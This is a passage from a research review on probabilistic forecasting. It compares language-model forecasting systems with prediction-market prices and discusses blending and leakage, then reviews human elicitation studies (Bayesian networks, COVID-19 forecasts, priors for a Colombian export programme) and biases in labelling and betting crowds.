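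Seeing the market price improved the models' Brier score from about 0.235 to 0.102, but copying the price would have given 0.085. One likely reason the models did worse than the price is that they were too cautious. About half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a price of 97% is correct, repeating it gives an expected Brier score of 0.029, while forecasting 85% gives 0.044. Alur and colleagues found that language models often hedge like this, sometimes answering 95% when the outcome is already certain.

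### How little models know without search

Models that weren't shown a market price also did poorly outside ForecastBench. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the text of Polymarket questions. Four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 on questions that the researchers classed as later than the models' training data. Using the overall rate of "yes" outcomes as the forecast for every question scored about 0.216.

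Traders have an advantage over a model that cannot read the news. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tried to remove it by comparing 15 models with the price on Manifold at the date when each model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were still 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. Some questions had been settled before that date, so a few models may have seen the answers. Lack of recent news therefore can't fully explain the gap. Traders also have the advantage of correcting each other and seeking out questions they know something about.

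Douven then pooled the 15 models' forecasts. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, a simple average scored 0.313 and a logistic regression fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241 (lower is better). The regression gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and it gave nine models negative weights. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, so even the regression's forecasts contained little information about these events.

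### 442 of 527 entries did worse than the market

Dominus also compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The correction is designed to keep the expected share of false findings at 5%. Without it, about 13 entries would have appeared significantly better by luck even if all 527 had been exactly as good as the market.

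The superforecasters' median forecast and an AI system called Cassi came closest to beating the market. Both pass the test without the correction. Dominus argues that omitting the correction is fair for these two, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. Whether Cassi now forecasts as well as the superforecasters is a separate dispute.

The test compared the 442 with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompts. It therefore doesn't quite support the post's description of them as worse than the price they were shown. On 3,175 settled questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so some of the 442 may have beaten the price they saw. Outside teams also don't publish their prompts, so some may not have used the price at all.

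In a simpler comparison, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) on the published leaderboard scored no higher than copying the older price would have. This count ignores sampling error, but it supports the same conclusion, that a leaderboard should show the score for copying next to the models' scores.

Index scores from different dates aren't directly comparable. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though they made all their forecasts in 2024. The questions added to the pool were harder for the market, which changed the number the organisers add back when they adjust for difficulty.

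### AIA Forecaster: adding a price to a good search

Alur and colleagues built a much more elaborate system at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research each question separately, choosing each new search after reading the results of the last. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them and runs more searches to resolve them. To counteract hedging, the system then multiplies the answer's log-odds by √3, the kind of extremizing that forecasters apply to the pooled forecasts of human crowds.

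The researchers tested the effects of search and the market price together on ForecastBench's 76 market questions from July 2024. They blocked the largest prediction-market sites so the agents could get the price only from the prompt.

| What the system used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |
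| *Price alone, copied* | *0.096* |

Without search, the system did worse than the price, even when it was shown the price. With search, it beat the price without being shown it, and did better still when it was.

The market price improved the agents' score by 0.013 without search and by 0.010 with it. If the price only summarized published news, it should have added almost nothing once the agents could search for that news. The traders may have known things the agents didn't find, or weighed the same reports better. But with only 76 questions, the difference between the two gains is very uncertain.

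The price was also a fairly weak baseline, because it was ten days old and came from a mixture of sources that included play-money markets. Alur and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark, MarketLiquid, from 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025. They excluded thinly traded markets and asked about each of the 322 at five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions.

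On these, the market scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126. A blend of the two scored 0.106, better than either. The best weight for the AI system was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. The five questions about each market overlap heavily, so the 1,610 questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

Blending didn't help on the 76 ForecastBench questions, where the system scored 0.075 and the blend 0.079. The system's score matches that of the version that had already seen the price, so the blend probably counted the price twice.

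### When a worse forecaster improves a blend

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still improve on it in a blend. Let A be the forecaster's Brier score, B the market's, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. If w is the forecaster's weight, then for any set of questions:

blend's Brier score = wA + (1 − w)B − w(1 − w)D

The first two terms are the weighted average of the two scores, and the last is the gain from disagreement. Some positive weight on the forecaster will beat the market if the forecaster's extra error, A − B, is smaller than its disagreement with the market, D. The best weight is then (1 − (A − B)/D)/2.

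The MarketLiquid scores imply a D of about 0.044, so the two forecasts typically differed by 21 percentage points. The AIA Forecaster's extra error was only 0.015. The formula gives a best weight of about a third, close to the weight Alur and colleagues estimated.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) got a different result in *ForecastGym*. They took 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, all priced between 10% and 90% at the time. Every two days they recorded what four commercial search services returned about each question. Once the events were over, they gave language models the saved results in order, without the market price, and asked for a forecast at each date.

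On the last date before each event, the average forecast of four models had a Brier score of 0.219, compared with 0.176 for the market. An equal blend of the two scored 0.189. A blend of 20% models and 80% market scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the market alone.

Tao and colleagues tried only these two weights, but the formula shows that no other positive weight would have worked either. Their scores imply a D of about 0.034, less than the models' extra error of 0.043. When they included the earlier dates, the two figures were about equal, so the best weight was close to zero. The market's lead of 0.003 over the 80–20 blend is small for 144 settled questions, and another batch of questions could easily reverse it.

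Another test showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price. The model kept about half of its original disagreement with the market and rarely copied the price outright. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. Gemini mostly moved part of the way towards the price, whereas a model that could identify the market's errors would keep its disagreement in those cases and drop it in others.

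A trading simulation gave a similar result. Whenever a model's forecast differed from the market price by more than five percentage points, the researchers bought the side the forecast favoured and sold at the next date. After trading costs, this lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, depending on the model. Prices tended to move further from the models' forecasts.

### BLF: the price as a starting point

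Murphy's BLF puts the crowd's forecast in the prompt as an anchor. As it searches, the system keeps a written record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and any open questions. For dataset questions, which have no market, the prompt can include a base rate from past questions of the same type. For example, the base rate is 0% for a tenfold jump in a measure of armed conflict and 58% for questions about share prices.

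The market price or the base rate, submitted unchanged, also serves as a baseline that needs no AI. On 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025, this baseline had a Brier Index of 69.9, compared with 73.3 for BLF. BLF was the only one of four AI systems to beat the baseline significantly overall.

Most of that evidence comes from the dataset questions, where BLF gained 4.5 points. For those questions, it had tools to look up past values and fit simple statistical models, and Murphy reports that including the base rate in the prompt made almost no difference.

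On market questions, BLF scored 83.8 and copying the price scored 81.5, a gap that could be due to chance. BLF was 0.1 points behind in the first of the two rounds and 5.1 ahead in the second. Copying the price scored only 70.9 in Dominus's analysis because that analysis covered a larger and harder set of questions.

BLF also had newer information than the baseline, which used the ten-day-old freeze value. BLF could search for later news and, for Polymarket and Manifold, look up prices until the due date. In Dominus's data, replacing the old price with the newer one improves the score by 1.3 index points, more than half of BLF's lead. Murphy suspects that the price histories added little beyond web search, but the comparison can't separate the effect of better judgment from that of newer information.

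Keeping a written record also seems to help Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the price in the prompt but no record, it scored 78.9 on market questions, below the score for copying the price. Keeping a record raised its score to 84.2. A record didn't help GPT-5.4, which scored 80.4 without one.

Murphy also tried moving the final answers towards the crowd's forecast, using a simplified version of the formula. Tuning on the benchmark reduced this adjustment to zero. This makes sense if the price in the prompt had already influenced the answers, since the adjustment would then count the price twice.

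One experiment used the market price as a prior in the strict sense. On 80 questions, the system started from the price, or from 50% if there was no market. A language model then rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The system added the logarithm of the ratio of the two ratings to the log-odds. Murphy multiplied these additions by a discount because search results often repeat each other.

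The starting probabilities had an index of 63.1. The best version of the Bayesian update raised it to 65.7, using a discount of 0.35 that Murphy chose on the same questions. BLF's informal method, in which the model writes down a new probability after each search, reached 70.4 with the same evidence. Bayes' rule needs accurate likelihoods, and a rating of how typical an article looks is a poor substitute for the article's probability.

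### Why the results differ

The age of the price and the kind of market help explain why the AIA Forecaster beat the price on ForecastBench but lost to it on MarketLiquid. A search can add more to an old price from a small market. But heavy trading can't explain the difference between MarketLiquid and ForecastGym. ForecastGym included markets with low, medium and high trading volumes, and the models tested on it still added nothing to the crowd's forecast.

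The difference in subjects doesn't explain it either. MarketLiquid left out sports, while more than half of ForecastGym's forecasts were about sports matches. But the ForecastGym models' Brier scores on sports were within 0.004 of the market's, and nearly all of their extra error came from other subjects, including album sales and review scores.

Search is a better explanation. Tao and colleagues had an AI judge examine the cases where models trailed the market badly. The judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. For one album, every search service returned sales projections of at most 46,000 copies, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Changing the search service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst of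 the four models.

The ForecastGym models couldn't run their own searches, because the researchers wanted them all to read the same evidence, whereas the AIA Forecaster's agents could follow up on whatever they found. The ForecastGym models could also update before traders did when the decisive fact was easy to find. After review scores for one release appeared online, all four models raised their forecasts sharply while the market stayed below 50%.

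The AIA Forecaster may also have scored better because its searches returned pages written after the forecast date. Its main tests used events that had already happened and relied on search services to hide later pages. Tao and colleagues checked how well such filters work by repeating their own searches after 60 events were over. Even with date filters on, the results revealed the answer to 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.224 with the results saved from the original searches to 0.080 with the filtered results that leaked the most.

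Alur and colleagues checked for this problem and estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained later information. Replacing every heavily flagged forecast with 50% raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. They also ran the system on markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 without seeing the market price, while the market scored 0.111. Leaks can't explain that result, but 64 markets are too few to show that the system was better.

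A stronger model might benefit less from seeing the market's forecast. ForecastGym's four models didn't include the most capable ones available in autumn 2026, and each answered once per date, whereas the AIA Forecaster combined ten answers and corrected for hedging. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.208 on the same evidence, still much worse than the market's 0.176. Better reasoning can't make up for facts missing from the search results, such as a sales figure.

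### Prices as the answer to learn

A developer can also train the model to predict market prices instead of outcomes. Prices are available before the event and contain less random noise. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, its outcome is still recorded as 0 or 1, whereas a price that is wrong by five percentage points is 0.65 or 0.75, much closer to the true probability.

A model trained on market prices also learns the market's errors. For the political contracts Le studied, training on a price of 70% would penalise a model for giving the corrected figure of 83%. Training on outcomes would eventually favour 83% over 70%, though it would take many similar events to distinguish the difference from noise.

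Scoring forecasts against prices causes the same problem. Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on open market questions against the crowd's forecast from the previous day. A model that copies a slightly older price does well on such a test even if the crowd is wrong. Alur and colleagues also measured the average squared distance between their system's forecasts and the prices of open markets, which was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without. This is reasonable evidence that search made the forecasts better informed, but this measure couldn't have shown that the system was better than the market, because only a perfect copy of the prices would score zero.

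A model that learned to reproduce market prices perfectly would add nothing to a blend, because D in the blending formula would be zero. It would be more useful for questions that have no market, where it could estimate what traders would say. Researchers would need to test its accuracy on those questions separately against outcomes, since a good score on questions with a price in the prompt may come more from the price than from the model's own forecasting ability.

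## Field studies: group judgments inside causal, epidemic and economic models

Most forecasting questions are about a single event, but intelligence analysts, epidemiologists and governments often need a model of how several things affect each other. Some researchers have asked groups of people to supply part of such a model.

### Drawing a causal model together

A Bayesian network consists of a diagram of causes and a table of probabilities for each variable. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a wet lawn. Rain and a sprinkler can each wet the grass, so the diagram has an arrow from each to the lawn. Suppose it rains on 30% of nights and the sprinkler runs on 20%, independently of the rain. The lawn's table has a row for each of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler. It gives a 0% chance of wet grass if neither happened and 100% otherwise.

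The lawn is then wet on 44% of mornings (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). Someone who finds it wet should raise the probability of rain from 30% to 68% (0.3/0.44) and that of the sprinkler from 20% to 45%. If she then learns that it rained, the probability that the sprinkler ran falls back to 20%, because the rain is enough to explain the wet grass. This last adjustment is called *explaining away*. People find it difficult, but software makes it automatically once someone has filled in the tables.

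BARD is a web application that small groups use to build such networks. Korb and colleagues developed it for a research programme of the US intelligence agencies. Team members choose the variables, draw the arrows, enter the probabilities, test the network and write a report. At each step they must publish their own answer before they can see anyone else's, then discuss and revise. This is a version of the *Delphi method*, which uses anonymous answers and repeated feedback so that people can learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior. A facilitator combines the members' work or picks the best report.

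To test BARD, the researchers randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams and another 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods that could in principle solve every problem. Everyone worked on three invented problems over five weeks. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for relevant facts in the explanation.

| Problem | Average score, working alone | Average score, BARD teams | Points available |
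|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 13 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 18 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 16 |

Teams outscored people working alone by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individual scores, which is a very large gap for a study of reasoning. The gap was widest in the second part of Kernel Error, which requires explaining away. It didn't grow in the second part of Cyberattack, where people have to combine overlapping pieces of evidence without counting them twice.

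The problems stated all the necessary probabilities so that each would have an undisputed answer. The experiment therefore shows that BARD helps people draw the right conclusions from probabilities they are given, but not that a group can supply accurate probabilities itself. A network with a wrong base rate will produce consistent but wrong answers.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the network from that of the group, since no group worked without BARD. In a companion experiment, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Desai and colleagues, 2020), individuals using BARD alone earned 48% of the available points, and people without BARD earned 32%. In the team experiment, teams using BARD earned 41% and participants without it earned 17%. This gap was wider mainly because the participants without BARD scored so low, and the teams scored lower than the individuals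 who used BARD alone. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence that working in groups helps, though Korb and colleagues interpret it that way. The companion experiment also drew on a different pool of volunteers, who worked in a laboratory and could earn bonuses for good answers, so comparing the two experiments reveals little about what the group added.

About half the participants in each arm of the team experiment dropped out. The teams could keep working because they averaged about five active members each, and they could also put several people's time into every report.

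Many real problems lack a large dataset from which to learn a causal model. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* describes getting both the causal links and the probabilities from medical experts instead. Most such experts have never seen a Bayesian network, so a specialist has to help them express what they know as one.

### Forecasting cases, or how fast a disease spreads

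Health agencies publish new COVID-19 counts regularly, so researchers can soon check forecasts against them. In summer 2021, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues ran a public contest to forecast weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead (*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, 2024). Ninety people took part over 13 weeks, and 21 of them described themselves as experts in infectious disease modelling or a related field.

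Participants could forecast in two ways. In a direct forecast, they adjusted the middle and width of a probability curve for the number of cases or deaths. Alternatively, they could forecast the *reproduction number*, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. They started from a computer estimate of its recent values and adjusted it. A transmission model then turned their forecast into infections with a renewal equation, which in its basic form is:

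I(t) = R(t) × Σ w(s) × I(t − s)

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t, R(t) is the reproduction number, and w(s) is the share of onward infections that happen s days after a person is infected. The model added delays for incubation and reporting to get the number of cases. To get deaths, it multiplied cases by a fixed fatality ratio and added another delay.

Asking people to estimate the reproduction number lets them focus on how a football tournament or the end of a lockdown will change the spread of a disease, while the computer accounts for the delays. But small errors in their estimates compound from week to week. If each infection took exactly a week to pass on, 100,000 weekly cases would become 207,000 after four weeks with a reproduction number of 1.2 and 286,000 with 1.3.

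The researchers pooled the forecasts by taking the median forecast at each quantile. They measured accuracy with the *weighted interval score*, a weighted average of the scores for many intervals, where lower is better. Each interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 for each unit between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. A 90% interval from 80 to 120 therefore scores 40 if the outcome is inside it and 240 if the outcome is 130.

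The table shows scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the score of the European Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from about ten research groups. A value below 1 means the forecasts were better than the Hub's.

| Method | Cases, log scale | Cases, plain counts | Deaths, log scale | Deaths, plain counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecast | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Through the reproduction number | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.10 |
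| Both pooled | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

On the log scale, a forecast of twice the true number is as bad as a forecast of half of it. With plain counts, the higher forecast has double the error of the lower one, and errors near the peak of a wave dominate the average. Case forecasts made through the reproduction number were too high around the July peak, so they did well on the log scale and badly on plain counts.

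For deaths, direct forecasts were clearly better on both scales. Their 90% intervals contained the true number of deaths in 11 of the 13 weeks, compared with 6 for forecasts made through the reproduction number. Most people who used both methods also did worse on deaths with the reproduction number, so the result isn't just due to different people choosing different methods.

The likely cause is the fatality ratio, which participants couldn't change. The model estimated it from the previous four weeks and held it constant, while vaccination, the Delta variant and a shift towards younger patients were changing the true ratio. If the model assumes that 0.4% of cases end in death and the true figure is 0.2%, it will predict twice as many deaths as occur, even from a perfect forecast of cases. Participants could see the number of cases their forecast implied but not the number of deaths, so they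 couldn't notice an implausible death forecast. Some may have been forecasting cases in effect, by adjusting the reproduction number until the case curve looked right.

The study has other weaknesses. Half the participants submitted only one forecast, and the researchers themselves made 22% of all the forecasts. The pooled crowd forecast was also one of the inputs to the Hub's combined forecast, which may have hidden some of the difference between the two. Participants could also consult any models they liked, so the study didn't test human judgment alone.

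An earlier study, *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022), found that a crowd beat the combined models on cases, with a relative score of 0.89, but did worse on deaths, with 1.26. The models may have done better on deaths because they can use the delay between cases and deaths. In the UK, where the relationship between cases and deaths was changing, direct human forecasts of deaths did about as well as the models or better. People may adjust faster to such changes, but UK deaths may also have been easy to predict because they rose so steadily that summer.

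### Chimeric forecasts

Researchers can also collect forecasts from people and models separately, then combine them. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) did this for weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. They ran six monthly surveys from January to June 2021, collecting forecasts from 68 people on Metaculus and 323 on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, and combined these with forecasts from 46 computer models.

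They converted every forecast to the same set of quantiles, seven for cases and 23 for deaths, and took a weighted average of each quantile. A linear pool averages probabilities instead. If one forecaster's interval runs from 90 to 110 and another's from 190 to 210, averaging the quantiles gives 140 to 160, a range that neither considered likely. A linear pool would keep both ranges. Averaging quantiles therefore works best when forecasters differ by small errors, and works badly when they expect different outcomes.

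Individual people did worse on average than individual models, but the crowd's combined forecast was about as good as the models'. Adding people's forecasts to the models' improved the forecasts of cases, but it did not clearly improve the forecasts of deaths and made some of them worse.

The improvement for cases is tentative because so many human forecasts were missing. By the models' deadline, the average person had skipped 71% of the forecasts due, and the average model 34%. McAndrew and colleagues tried ten ways of handling the gaps. The best cut the average score by 8,624, measured in cases, while equally weighting only the forecasters who never missed a survey cut it by about 2,800. With ten methods and only six surveys, part of the best method's lead could easily be luck. The weights for the last survey could draw on only five earlier ones, and cases were mostly falling throughout,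 so the study can't show how the combination would perform in a new wave.

### Priors about a programme for Colombian firms

Governments often test expensive programmes on too few firms to get a precise answer, and a prior should be most useful in these cases. In 2018 Colombia offered 100 firms, chosen at random from 200 applicants, about 190 hours of management consulting to help them export more. Before any results came in, Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager asked seven senior officials, eleven academics and managers from ten of the participating firms what they expected (*Bayesian Impact Evaluation with Informative Priors*, 2023).

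Each person gave a full distribution by spreading stones over a grid of possible effects. The question was about the average effect on all firms offered a place, including any that turned it down. Managers did not have to predict how their own firms would do, which gave them less reason to exaggerate.

The researchers counted each group's stones in every range and fitted a smooth curve to the totals. This method is a linear pool, so asking more academics does not automatically make the prior narrower.

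The table compares the groups' median expectations with the estimates from the experiment. A product–country combination is one type of product sold to one country, such as cosmetics to Ecuador.

| Effect on | Officials | Academics | Firms | Estimate, 2019 | Estimate, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms exporting (percentage points) | 13 | 6 | 10 | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| Products exported per firm | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
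| Countries exported to per firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Product–country combinations per firm | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Share of firms exporting a new combination (percentage points) | 13 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | −7.7 |

If the estimates are roughly right, all three groups shared a bias toward optimism about every outcome. They overestimated the effect of the consulting on exports, not the number of firms that would take part. Their median predictions for take-up ranged from 58% to 73%, and at least 83% of the firms received consulting.

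Part of the error may have come from a change in the programme that people judging the original plan could not have known about. As the programme went on, the government put more emphasis on general productivity, and some consultants advised firms to concentrate on the domestic market. The firms' general management improved, but their exporting practices did not.

### How far the data moved each group

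Iacovone and colleagues used the experiment's results to update each group's prior. They also ran the analysis with a very weak prior and got almost the same answer as with standard statistics, so the differences between the groups' updated estimates came from their prior beliefs.

For the share of firms exporting, the data outweighed the priors. The standard 95% interval for 2019 ran from −9 to 8 percentage points, and the posterior intervals based on the priors of officials, academics and firms were nearly the same. Officials had said how large an effect would justify expanding the programme. The posterior probability of an effect that large on this outcome was about 1%, whichever group's prior the researchers used.

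The priors had more influence on the number of product–country combinations. For 2019, the data alone gave an interval from −1.9 to 1.9. The firms' prior narrowed it to between −0.8 and 1.8, and the officials' prior to between −0.03 and 2.1. Iacovone and colleagues present this as a gain in precision from priors that agreed with the data. The officials' interval is 45% narrower than the one from the data alone, but its centre also moved from zero to about one extra combination per firm. Their prior had put 95% of its probability between 0.5 and 5, so it gave little probability to the programme having no effect. The narrower interval is an improvement only if that prior was sound, and the negative estimate for 2020 is a reason to doubt that it was.

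The data hardly moved the officials' and firms' priors about the value of exports. Nearly half the firms exported nothing in 2019 and a few exported millions of dollars' worth, so the estimate was very uncertain. It was −0.38, with a standard error of 0.49, on the researchers' scale, which resembles a logarithm but allows zeros. The officials' median was 0.12. If their prior were a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the data would get 4% of the weight and the posterior mean would be 0.10.

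This can mislead a government that looks only at the posterior. The probability that the programme had done enough to justify expansion was often much higher for export value than for other outcomes, but mainly because the experiment provided so little evidence on exports. An official who saw that probability without the prior might mistake his own earlier opinion for a result of the experiment.

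The study can't show whether any of the posteriors was closer to the truth than the data alone, because nobody knows the programme's true effect. Testing this would take a second, larger trial, or many programmes with priors collected in advance. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager (2025) suggest that future experiments could use these posteriors as their priors. In *Bringing informative priors into your experiment*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, McKenzie recommends the method for small, expensive trials with firms, schools or clinics. It is less useful for online experiments, where researchers can easily add participants.

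### Language models in place of experts

Recruiting and questioning experts takes time, so researchers have started asking language models for priors instead. In *Had Enough of Experts?*, Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues (2024) compared the two. In an earlier study, six psychology researchers had given distributions for the typical effect sizes and correlations in their fields, and Selby and colleagues put similar questions to several models.

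The models' priors for correlations had little in common with the experts'. GPT-4 gave a symmetric hump, and the other models put most of the probability near the ends of the scale. For effect sizes, GPT-4's priors were centred on about 0.5 standard deviations, while most of the other models' priors favoured smaller effects. Telling a model to act as an expert in a particular branch of psychology made no noticeable difference.

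A second test, which used weather records, is more informative, because a model can differ from six psychologists without being wrong. Selby and colleagues asked the models for typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities, then counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed to predict as well as each prior. In many cases it needed none, because the prior was confident and wrong. The priors were more useful for some of the larger cities, which probably appear more often in training data. GPT-4 and the other models tested are now far behind the best available, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

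Later work has focused on building priors automatically. In *LLM-Prior*, Huang (2025) uses a language model to turn a written description into a probability distribution. When the description said that someone was "quite confident" a coin was fair, Gemini 2.5 produced Beta(5, 5), which carries only as much weight as ten flips. Many people who call themselves quite confident would want to see more than ten flips before changing their minds. In another test, the model described the waiting times between a geyser's eruptions, but the prompt already gave the two typical times, 55 and 80 minutes. These experiments therefore test whether a model can translate a stated belief into a distribution, not whether it can supply an expert's knowledge.

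Huang also proposes combining priors from several models with a logarithmic pool. For two beta distributions with equal weights, this averages their parameters, so Beta(6, 4) and Beta(4, 6) become Beta(5, 5). The prior's strength, which is the sum of its parameters, stays at 10 instead of rising to 20. This is a sensible precaution with language models because they were trained on much of the same text and are likely to share mistakes.

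*Distribird* (Süli, Eigner and Hollós, 2026) uses a team of AI agents to search the scientific literature for measured values, weigh them by relevance and fit a prior to them. On 24 quantities from ten scientific fields, the resulting priors were about as good as those from a single prompt to a language model, but cost considerably more to produce. The main advantage was in recognising questions that have no answer. When the researchers asked about invented quantities or internal software settings, the single prompt returned a confident prior in 11 of 30 cases. Distribird is designed to decline such requests, and it lists the papers behind every prior it produces. The benchmark compared one AI method with another, so it doesn't show whether either could replace a panel of experts.

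Published research can also be a worse source of priors than people's judgments. Iacovone and colleagues built a fourth prior from earlier studies. It predicted 4.5 extra product–country combinations per firm, three times the highest median among the groups they asked. They calculated this by multiplying the expected improvement in export practices by the observed relationship between those practices and exports. But firms that already export a lot have more reason to adopt such practices, so the relationship probably overstates the effect of better practices on exports. An AI system that used the same published figures would produce the same overestimate unless it or someone checking its sources recognised the problem.

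## Audits: human biases that survive pooling

Iacovone and colleagues questioned three groups in Colombia, and all three were too optimistic, so averaging their answers would not have removed the bias. A shared error like this enters the prior or the training labels and can then affect a model's answers.

### Labellers miss what is rare

People who search for something rare often overlook it. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. People say "no" more often when targets are rare, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, and the opposite happens when targets are common.

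*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into "blasts", which are cancerous, and other cells. When blasts made up 10% of the pictures, the average student missed 51% of them. Pooling answers by majority vote reduced most kinds of error, but at this 10% rate a majority of seven missed more blasts than a single student. Majority voting amplifies whatever most people do, so if each labeller independently misses 60% of blasts, a majority of three misses 65% and a majority of seven misses 71%.

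Saying "no" more often is partly sensible, because someone who knows that only one cell in ten is a blast should want stronger evidence before calling a cell a blast. But if seven people each make that allowance and then vote, their vote in effect counts the low base rate seven times.

The researchers then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. A third of the images had known answers, which the app used to give feedback and rank participants. The rest stood in for the images a developer would want labelled, and 20% of them were blasts. The 290 participants were in four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for two groups and 50% for the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

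Balanced feedback made people miss fewer blasts and raise more false alarms when labelling the same images. With unbalanced feedback, individuals missed 35% to 40% of blasts. Pooling the yes-or-no votes of nine people still left 28% undetected, but averaging probabilities left far fewer. For example, if five people give a cell a 40% chance of being a blast and four give it 90%, the vote is "no" but the average is 62%.

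Epping and colleagues also corrected the probabilities with a curve fitted to the feedback images:

log-odds of the corrected answer = a × log-odds of the original answer + k

The number a stretches or shrinks the answers, as extremizing does, and k shifts them all up or down. Applying the curve to each person separately backfired. Individuals now missed nearly 60% of blasts, and the average of nine people missed about 55%. This is probably because someone who can barely tell the cells apart is well calibrated only if she stays close to the base rate of 20%, so she rarely goes above 50%, and the average of such cautious answers is cautious too. In one example, when the crowd gave cells a 29% to 43% chance of being blasts, about 75% of them were.

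A second curve, fitted to the crowd's averages, corrected this. The crowd's misses fell to about 9% of blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of the images without a blast. In 1,000 images containing 200 blasts, the crowd would miss 18 blasts, compared with 56 for yes-or-no votes, but it would raise about 24 false alarms, somewhat more than the votes would.

The researchers trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on new images. The classifiers mostly reproduced the labellers' errors. Those trained on yes-or-no votes from the groups with unbalanced feedback missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. Those trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts and were by far the best calibrated, although every classifier was less well calibrated than its labels.

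This is strong evidence that a labelling error can pass into a model and that a developer can correct it, at least for one kind of image. But the researchers never tried correcting only the crowd's averages, so correcting the individual judgments first may have been unnecessary.

### Bettors who back the favourite

Feedback helped the labellers, but it doesn't always reduce a shared error. Bets on American football often use a *point spread*. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by more than seven. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues had fans bet more than $20,000 over a season against spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage. The crowd still picked the favourite 89% of the time, and 83% of the time when the researchers told bettors that the spreads had been raised.

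The bias also grew during the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that bettors explained their wins and losses in ways that encouraged them to keep following their intuition. *intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence* describes a related account by Simmons and Nelson, in which people stick with a confident intuition unless the information against it is strong. Bettors easily feel confident about which team will win, and that confidence carries over to the harder question of whether it will win by enough.

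The bias disappeared when the crowd estimated the difference in points between the teams instead of choosing which team to bet on. Nobody trained a model on these bets, but a developer who used the bettors' choices as soft labels would teach the model that favourites nearly always beat an inflated spread. Training on the estimates would avoid this, and the developer could compare them with any spread.

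A larger crowd may increase a bias. In *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Shank finds that the share of wagers on the favourite rises as more people bet. Games that attract the most bets may also attract more casual bettors, so crowd size alone may not explain the rise.

### Prices at the ends of the scale

The favourite–longshot bias, which makes unlikely outcomes too expensive and likely ones too cheap, matters most for prices near 0% or 100%. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, looked for the bias in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers lost over 60% of the money they spent on contracts costing 10 cents or less, after fees. They made a small profit on contracts above 50 cents.

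They also fitted a straight line to profits before fees, which gave an average profit in cents of −1.74 + 0.034 × price. A 5-cent contract therefore lost about 1.6 cents, so the event happened about 3.4% of the time. A 95-cent contract gained about 1.5 cents, and the line crosses zero at 51 cents. The bias appeared in both heavily traded and quiet markets, though it was weaker in 2025.

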